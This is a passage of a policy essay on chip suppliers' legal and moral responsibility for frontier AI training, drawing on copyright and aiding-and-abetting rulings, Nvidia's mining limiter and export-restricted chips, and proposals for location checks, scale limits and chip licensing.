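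In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in Grokster, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Internet access has such uses, and Cox had discouraged copying. Knowing about the copying and failing to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable. Posner's requirement that a provider show that prevention would cost too much is hard to reconcile with this ruling.

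Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She thought the earlier cases had left room for other kinds of liability, including aiding and abetting. She also objected that Thomas had made part of a 1998 statute pointless. The statute protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but providers don't need that protection if they face no risk of liability. Under Thomas's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who told it that a more scrupulous company had cut him off after years of piracy.

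Sotomayor still thought Cox should win, because the notices identified connections rather than the people using them. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone would probably use the connection to infringe again, but not which member of the household was responsible or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password.

### Social media, guns and aiding and abetting

A person aids and abets a wrong by knowingly helping someone else commit it, intending it to succeed. Sotomayor relied on two recent rulings about this broader doctrine. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had helped ISIS carry out a terrorist attack by hosting and promoting its material. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment and their services were too remotely connected to the attack.

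In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. The justices had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who then sold to the dealers. Mexico had not plausibly shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels, and it had not identified any specific criminal sale they had helped with. This defense succeeded for a product designed to shoot people, so it doesn't depend on the product having mostly benign uses. A maker of missiles or graphics cards could use it equally well if it sold through intermediaries and didn't know who the wrongdoers were.

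The doctrine is stricter with suppliers who know how the recipient will use the product. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat the supplier as intending to help with the shooting, even if he hopes it won't happen. Sotomayor gave this example to explain that courts may infer intention from knowledge when a result is certain or substantially certain.

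### American chips in Russian weapons

Courts may soon have to consider makers of general-purpose chips directly. On 10 December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five suits in Dallas County, Texas, against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They allege that the companies' chips ended up in Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones (Kohanets, *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*, 2025). Their lawyers call this a "merchants of death" case (Euromaidan Press, *Merchants of death*, 2025), applying the arms-dealer charge to companies whose chips go into all kinds of ordinary electronics.

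The plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence. They say, in a passage quoted by The Texas Lawbook, that government agencies, investigators and journalists had given the companies "extensive notice" that their products were reaching weapons programmes, and that the companies failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Mouser said it would respond in court. A year later, there seems to be no public report of a ruling in any of the five suits.

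Another group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a New York networking company, in federal court in Manhattan. They claim that its long-range wireless equipment carried communications for Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* (August 2026). *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, an analysis by the law firm Littler, suggests that more such cases may follow.

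*U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (YAC News, November 2026) reported that a drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. If so, chips were still reaching Russia's weapons factories after the Texas suits began, although this doesn't show that any particular manufacturer was careless. Small, cheap chips pass through many distributors and are far harder to trace than a rack of AI accelerators.

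A negligence claim is more useful for ethics than the Betamax test because it depends on whether the seller took reasonable care given what it knew. The chips' lawful uses are still relevant, since a precaution that deprived hospitals of electronics would hardly be reasonable, but they don't by themselves show that the seller took reasonable care.

### The tests applied to a chip supplier

A court can't hold anyone liable for helping with an infringement that nobody committed. Training a frontier model is lawful in itself, however separate disputes over copyrighted training data are resolved. To compare the tests, therefore, suppose that Congress banned frontier training by any laboratory that had failed a safety inspection, that one such laboratory trained a frontier model anyway, and that courts applied each test by analogy.

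A shop sold graphics cards to strangers, including one of the laboratory's employees. A large supplier delivered 20,000 accelerators directly to the laboratory, knowing that it had failed the inspection and would train the model anyway.

| Test | Shop | Large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses (Betamax) | Not liable | Not liable, because accelerators have many lawful uses |
| Cost of prevention (Aimster) | Not liable, because checking every buyer would cost too much | Liable if banned training is a substantial use, because refusing one known buyer is easy |
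| Inducement (Grokster) | Not liable | Liable if it actively encouraged the banned training |
| Inducement or tailoring only (Cox) | Not liable | Not liable for its knowledge alone |
| Aiding and abetting (Sotomayor) | Not liable | Probably liable, because it knew who would break the law and that they were sure to do it |

The shop is not liable under any of the tests. The large supplier's liability depends on whether the court considers the product, what the supplier encouraged or what it knew about the customer.

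Even chips designed for training would pass the Betamax test, since most training would remain lawful. For the same reason, advertising them as good for frontier training would not amount to inducing banned training. Help from the supplier's engineers would be harder to defend. Sotomayor's examples of inducement include instructing people how to infringe, and Posner counted Aimster's tutorial as an invitation to infringe. If the engineers showed the laboratory how to carry out the banned run, the supplier's role would go well beyond knowing about it. Their help would also look like the special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*.

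If the supplier had sold the chips to a cloud company that rented them to several laboratories, it would be more like the gun manufacturers. It could point out that it didn't know which laboratory was breaking the law, unless it had deliberately avoided finding out.

A cloud company would also have to consider vicarious liability, which Thomas's opinion in Cox did not change. Such liability applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Posner's example is a dance hall whose hired bands play copyrighted songs without permission. Cox escaped it because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A cloud company that charged by the hour for the banned training would profit directly from it and could switch off the machines.

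### Protecting lawful users

Some of the reasons behind the Betamax rule are moral as well as legal. People who record a football match have done nothing to deserve losing their recorders. The trial judge in the Betamax case called a ban on the recorder "an extremely harsh remedy", whatever the proportion of illegal use. Anyone who wanted to stop all sales of GPUs because of frontier training would have to answer the same objection, since patients who need scans and children who play video games have done nothing to deserve the loss either.

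The rule also protects uses that nobody has thought of yet. Posner observed that people later used video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented, which gave the studios an enormous new market. If Universal and Disney had won, they might have lost that market. Frontier AI may also bring benefits that nobody foresees, and it would be unfair to ignore them. But uncertainty about video recorders was mostly a reason to allow them because they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whereas the uncertainty about frontier training includes some of the worst possible outcomes.

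Fear of liability can also make suppliers too cautious. If Cox had faced huge damages for every infringer it missed, it might have disconnected whole families, student halls or hospitals because of one person's downloads. Similarly, a chipmaker that had to pay for any harm its customers caused might refuse to supply universities and small firms that it couldn't afford to investigate. This is a good argument for clear rules, and for modest duties for suppliers when they sell to small buyers.

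However, these arguments are strongest when the supplier can't separate the lawful uses from the unlawful ones. Posner thought this explained the Betamax ruling, since Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it. The arguments are weaker for a chipmaker that can refuse to supply one laboratory and still supply hospitals.

### Why the law is a poor guide to blame

Copyright owners can usually recover their losses in money. In the Betamax case, the studios' experts admitted that time-shifting alone would cause "not a great deal of harm", and the Cox jury could put a price on each song. It makes sense to let sellers take some risks with other people's copyrights if the worst result is a loss that someone can repay, but no one could repay the losses from a catastrophe. The justices seemed to wonder whether the seriousness of the harm should matter. They asked at the Cox hearing whether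 the same standard would apply if a provider knew that a customer was using its service for sex trafficking, according to AEI's *Supreme Court Questions Broadband Provider Liability for User Misconduct*.

Judges also have reasons for restraint that a chipmaker does not. Stevens left it to Congress to respond to new technology, and Thomas was reluctant to extend liability beyond what Congress had written into the statute. Both had to decide what a court may order, not whether the seller had behaved well. Cox can be free of liability and still deserve criticism for keeping customers it knew were infringing. After the ruling, the head of the record industry's trade association still accused Cox of having "knowingly facilitated theft" (PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*), and nothing in Thomas's opinion shows that the accusation is unfair.

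The copyright and patent rules also don't cover recklessness, the fault that critics most often see in chip suppliers. Ochoa explains that a company induces patent infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent, or is wilfully blind to that fact. Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk is not enough. Critics think a chipmaker knows of a serious risk that its customers will cause a catastrophe and sells anyway, but few think it is certain that they will. Sotomayor's approach wouldn't cover recklessness either. Under it, a supplier that was certain its customer would copy ten songs could be liable for intending to help, while one that saw a 1% chance of a disaster would not be, even though the second supplier may be far more to blame ethically.

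A supplier can still be responsible when there is no direct infringer, since people can be responsible for a risk without being anyone's accomplice. People sold asbestos legally for decades, but a seller who knew it was dangerous could not excuse himself by pointing out that his customers were building ordinary houses.

Trademark law offers a better model for large sales. Under a 1982 Supreme Court ruling that Ochoa discusses, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a customer when it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer is infringing a trademark. The number of honest customers or other uses for the product doesn't matter. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge this rule now that the Court has rejected a very similar one for copyright. Even if courts abandon the rule, a chipmaker could adopt a moral version of it and stop supplying a laboratory once it has good reason to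 believe that the laboratory is taking unjustified risks.

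## Can a chipmaker restrict particular uses?

A chipmaker that doesn't want to turn a customer away could instead sell a chip that does some jobs badly. Nvidia tried this in 2021 with graphics cards that slowed down when mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency.

### Nvidia and the Ethereum miners

Until 2022, the Ethereum network paid people called miners to maintain its record of transactions. Miners competed to add the next entry by finding a number that met the network's conditions, which their computers could only do by repeated guessing. A graphics card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, lists the RTX 3080, a gaming card, with a hash rate of about 98 million and estimated earnings of $11.75 a day in September 2021. Gamers were competing with miners to buy these cards, and a miner who bought one at its launch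 price of $699 could earn that back in two months, before the cost of electricity.

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 graphics card was due to go on sale, Nvidia announced a restriction on it. Matt Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), on the company's blog, that the card's driver, the software that lets a computer use it, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by about half. Nvidia did not object to mining itself, and in the same announcement it launched a line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which had no display outputs and so were useless to gamers.

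The restriction soon failed for a time because in March Nvidia mistakenly released a driver for software developers that left out part of the limiter. Miners quickly noticed. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia withdrew the driver and said it had inadvertently included internal development code.

In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly manufactured RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the new cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards people had already bought would not change. By January 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards Nvidia was shipping from that generation had the limiter.

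In May 2022, about 14 months after Nvidia's first card with a cryptocurrency-mining limiter went on sale, Cibean reported in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that software from the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on most of the limited cards. The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining, a change its developers describe in *The Merge*. The next month, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* cited reports that Nvidia's latest drivers no longer restricted the cards.

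### Did gamers benefit?

Wuebbling had promised gamers more cards at better prices. Prices showed little sign of improving in the resale market, where many people had to shop because stores had sold out. Wilson found that four Nvidia models sold for between 154% and 257% of their launch prices from June to September 2021, with the RTX 3080 averaging $1,661. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022) reports that the RTX 3080 was selling for $1,783 on eBay at the start of January 2022.

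By July it had fallen to $707. Tom's Hardware attributes the general fall in prices to miners selling their cards as mining became unprofitable. The limiter was probably not the main cause, because AMD's competing cards had no limiter and their prices fell by about as much. The RX 6800's price fell 59%, for example, and the RTX 3080's fell 60%.

Wilson's model of the market helps explain why halving the hash rate might not have been enough. In the model, the most a miner will pay for a card is proportional to its hash rate and to the price of Ethereum. Halving the hash rate should therefore halve what miners would pay for an RTX 3080, from $1,661 to about $830, which is still more than the $699 launch price. A miner who managed to find a card with the limiter at that price could have earned the money back in about four months. Miners could also switch to other cryptocurrencies that the limiter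 didn't affect.

Wilson found a significant link between Ethereum's price and graphics-card prices for two of the four models he studied. When Ethereum's price rose by 1% in a day, the price of an RTX 3080 typically rose by 0.22%, and that of an RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found a stronger connection, with second-hand prices moving almost in lockstep with Ethereum's. Wilson doesn't separate limited cards from older ones, so his figures can't be used to estimate how much the limiter lowered the price of a particular card.

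Miners dismissed the limiter. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* quotes one miner with about 95 cards who called it pointless, and another who bought nearly 30 limited cards because they were easier to find. NiceHash said the limiter had not discouraged miners at all. But interviews with people who bought the cards can't show how many others decided not to, and NiceHash had an interest in keeping people mining.

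Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. Its mining processors brought in $550 million that year, about 2% of its revenue, but only $24 million in the final quarter. One possible reason is that miners could resell gaming cards to gamers when mining became unprofitable, but not mining processors, which had no display outputs. Nobody seems to have shown that gamers gained much from the limiter, though prices might have been even higher without it.

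### A licence clause and a slower link

Around the start of 2018, Nvidia changed the licence for the drivers of its GeForce and Titan gaming cards to forbid using the drivers in data centres. Nvidia sells the card but only licenses the software, and the card is much less useful without it, so the contract gives Nvidia some control over how the card is used after the sale. Sony had no such control over a video recorder once it was sold.

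Nvidia told The Register that its gaming cards weren't designed to run around the clock in hot, crowded racks, and that it didn't intend to stop researchers who used them on a smaller scale. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) suggested a commercial motive for the new clause. A top gaming card cost $699, while Nvidia's data-centre card, the V100, cost over $9,000. The V100 was far faster, but a technician at a medical research facility said gaming cards were good enough for much of the facility's work. Under the clause, such a buyer could have to pay about 13 times as much per card.

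The 2018 clause restricted AI in data centres but made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Mining also runs cards hard all day, so the exception is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's concern about heat. *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) suggests that Nvidia might have been happy to take short-term sales from miners, while it had a longer-term interest in selling expensive chips for AI. In 2021 Nvidia restricted mining but not AI.

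Export law led Nvidia to restrict a chip in a different way, by slowing its connection to other chips. In 2022 the US government limited sales to China of chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, if they were also fast enough at arithmetic. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, so the company offered Chinese customers the A800, with a link speed of 400 GB per second. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The government imposed the rule for security reasons, and Nvidia made the A800 to keep its Chinese customers. Fortune (2023) reported that the controls had threatened to cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

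Slowing the links between chips is a sensible way to hinder frontier training, because the chips in a large run have to exchange so much data, but a cut of a third doesn't hinder it much. If a 100-day run spends 30 days moving data, and all of that data crosses the slower links, the transfers would take 45 days and the whole run 115. A developer could make up most of the lost time by buying more chips. In October 2023 the government moved to tighten the restrictions.

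These cases show that a chipmaker can restrict one use of a general-purpose product with little effect on the others. Nvidia has done so through software, contracts and hardware changes when it had a commercial reason, so it can't claim that restricting a use is impossible in principle. It can still argue that frontier training is much harder to single out than cryptocurrency mining.

### Why frontier training is harder to recognise

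Ethereum miners all ran the same published algorithm, which repeatedly made the same unusual demands on a card's memory. Nvidia's driver only had to recognise that pattern to detect mining. It may not be possible to distinguish training a frontier model from training a model that finds tumours in this way, because both consist mostly of the same operations.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing than training a small medical model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each fragment of data, training a medical model with a billion parameters on 100 billion fragments of text and images takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about two and a half weeks. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations takes more than 160,000 times as much computing. Each H100 in that run would do much the same arithmetic as the one training the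 medical model, but it would also exchange data with thousands of others.

A supplier therefore has to look for signs of scale rather than a particular kind of calculation. None of the signs is conclusive:

| Sign | Who is best placed to notice it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An order for thousands of accelerators | Manufacturer | A cloud company with many small tenants |
| Fast links joining all of them | Manufacturer or network supplier | A large scientific simulation |
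| One job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks | Cloud company | A large but harmless model, such as one for weather |
| Heavy computing with little internet traffic | Cloud company | Almost any long calculation on stored data |

Few organisations show all four, so the manufacturer or cloud company could ask those few what they are doing.

Chips could also limit scale directly. A manufacturer might let each accelerator use fast links only within a fixed group of, say, 1,000 chips. This would not affect a hospital with eight chips, but a developer with a single group of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for the run of 10²⁶ operations. The developer could join several groups with slower connections, but training would take longer than if fast links connected all the chips. That delay might shrink each year as engineers get better at training across separate clusters.

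A limit on scale would restrict the rest of frontier research less. Many of the experiments behind a new model need only a modest number of chips, and developers can divide much of reinforcement learning among small groups of them. If algorithms keep improving, developers will be able to train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to keep up would eventually affect drug companies and university laboratories.

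### Location checks, licences and built-in limits

The proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, concerns where a chip is rather than what it computes. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported AI chips or checking inventories of them. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as a significant endorsement. Congress has not yet passed the package.

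One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to a machine nearer the server.

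People disagree about whether the industry can do this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November, it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software.

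The bill also leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would accept any one of several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a dishonest owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Manufacturers would have up to a year before the requirement took effect.

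Licensing would give a supplier more control. A chipmaker could build chips that need a new digital code every three months and slow down or stop without one. If it learned in March that a laboratory had abandoned its safety precautions, it could withhold the next code from chips it had delivered in February. None of the three bills Faisal describes would require chips to have such licensing or to limit the size of a training run.

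The strongest objection to licensing is that it creates a security risk. If a chipmaker can switch off a laboratory's accelerators, so can anyone who steals its signing keys, and the same attack could stop a hospital's machines. Nvidia's accidental release of an unrestricted driver shows that even a capable company can mishandle the software that a restriction depends on. A flaw in a universal off switch could shut down data centres around the world, which would be far more serious than gamers missing out on some cards because a limiter failed.

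A location check need only reveal roughly where a chip is, although a complete record of chip locations would show competitors how much computing a company had and where it was expanding. Reports on what the chips were computing would intrude far more on customers' privacy. A chip could instead report only that a job had passed a certain size, but customers would have to trust that it reported nothing else.

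Trust is a particular problem abroad. A foreign government might reasonably worry that the United States would disable its chips during a trade dispute, so it might buy from Huawei instead. A fixed limit on link speed avoids this problem, since it needs no contact with the manufacturer and nobody can use it to switch the chip off. But it is also the least flexible option, because it can't make an exception for a medical laboratory that needs a large cluster, and the manufacturer can't tighten it after the sale.

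### How far "ought implies can" excuses a supplier

Philosophers often appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", which they usually associate with Immanuel Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If no restriction can reliably prevent dangerous training, a chipmaker can't have a duty to prevent it by restricting its chips.

A chipmaker that can't prevent every misuse may still have a duty to reduce the danger. Similarly, a ferry company should carry lifeboats even if some passengers might drown anyway. The doctrine of double effect includes a duty to reduce harmful side effects, and that duty applies even to measures that are only partly effective. The Chip Security Act would set a similar standard by requiring checks "to the maximum extent practicable, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate".

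A partial restriction is worth adopting if it prevents more expected harm than the benefit it takes away. In the earlier example of 1,000 sales, the expected loss from a catastrophe was 1,000 units and the benign sales did 950 units of good. A restriction that stopped a fifth of the danger would prevent 200 units of expected harm. If it made the chips 5% less useful to benign buyers, they would lose 47.5 units of benefit, and the supplier should adopt it. If it made the chips 25% less useful, the loss would be 237.5 units, and the restriction would do more harm than good. A restriction can also backfire by sending dangerous buyers to a supplier that imposes no conditions, or by making the original supplier careless about everything the restriction doesn't cover.

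A restriction can also be worth imposing even if people eventually defeat it. The mining limiter worked at least partly for about a year, and a similar delay in dangerous training could be valuable if researchers used it to improve safety. Miners were also unusually hard to restrain because they were numerous, mostly anonymous, and able to share a bypass online. A law-abiding frontier developer would have to tamper with tens of thousands of chips while relying on the manufacturer for repairs and new orders. A limit that smugglers could defeat might therefore still restrain the companies most likely to lose control of a very capable model by accident.

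Companies often call a measure infeasible when they mean that it is expensive or that customers would dislike it. Those may be good reasons not to adopt it, but unlike real impossibility, they have to be weighed against the danger. Nvidia made some of its cards less attractive to miners, who were paying customers, to keep gamers. It would be strange if it could accept that cost for gamers but no comparable cost to reduce a serious risk of catastrophe.

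People can also be to blame for being unable to meet an obligation. A man who gambles away the money he owes may be unable to repay it, but he had a duty not to gamble it away. Chip designers make decisions years before a chip reaches its buyers, and they can't easily add secure hardware after it is sold. So a company that expects to need location checks or limits on scale should at least work on them now. Otherwise, it may be responsible for its chips lacking those features later, because it chose to leave them out.

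The principle applies only to what a supplier cannot do, and a supplier can always decline an order. If Nvidia couldn't find any restriction that made a particular frontier contract acceptably safe, it would not be at fault for that, but it could still turn down the contract.
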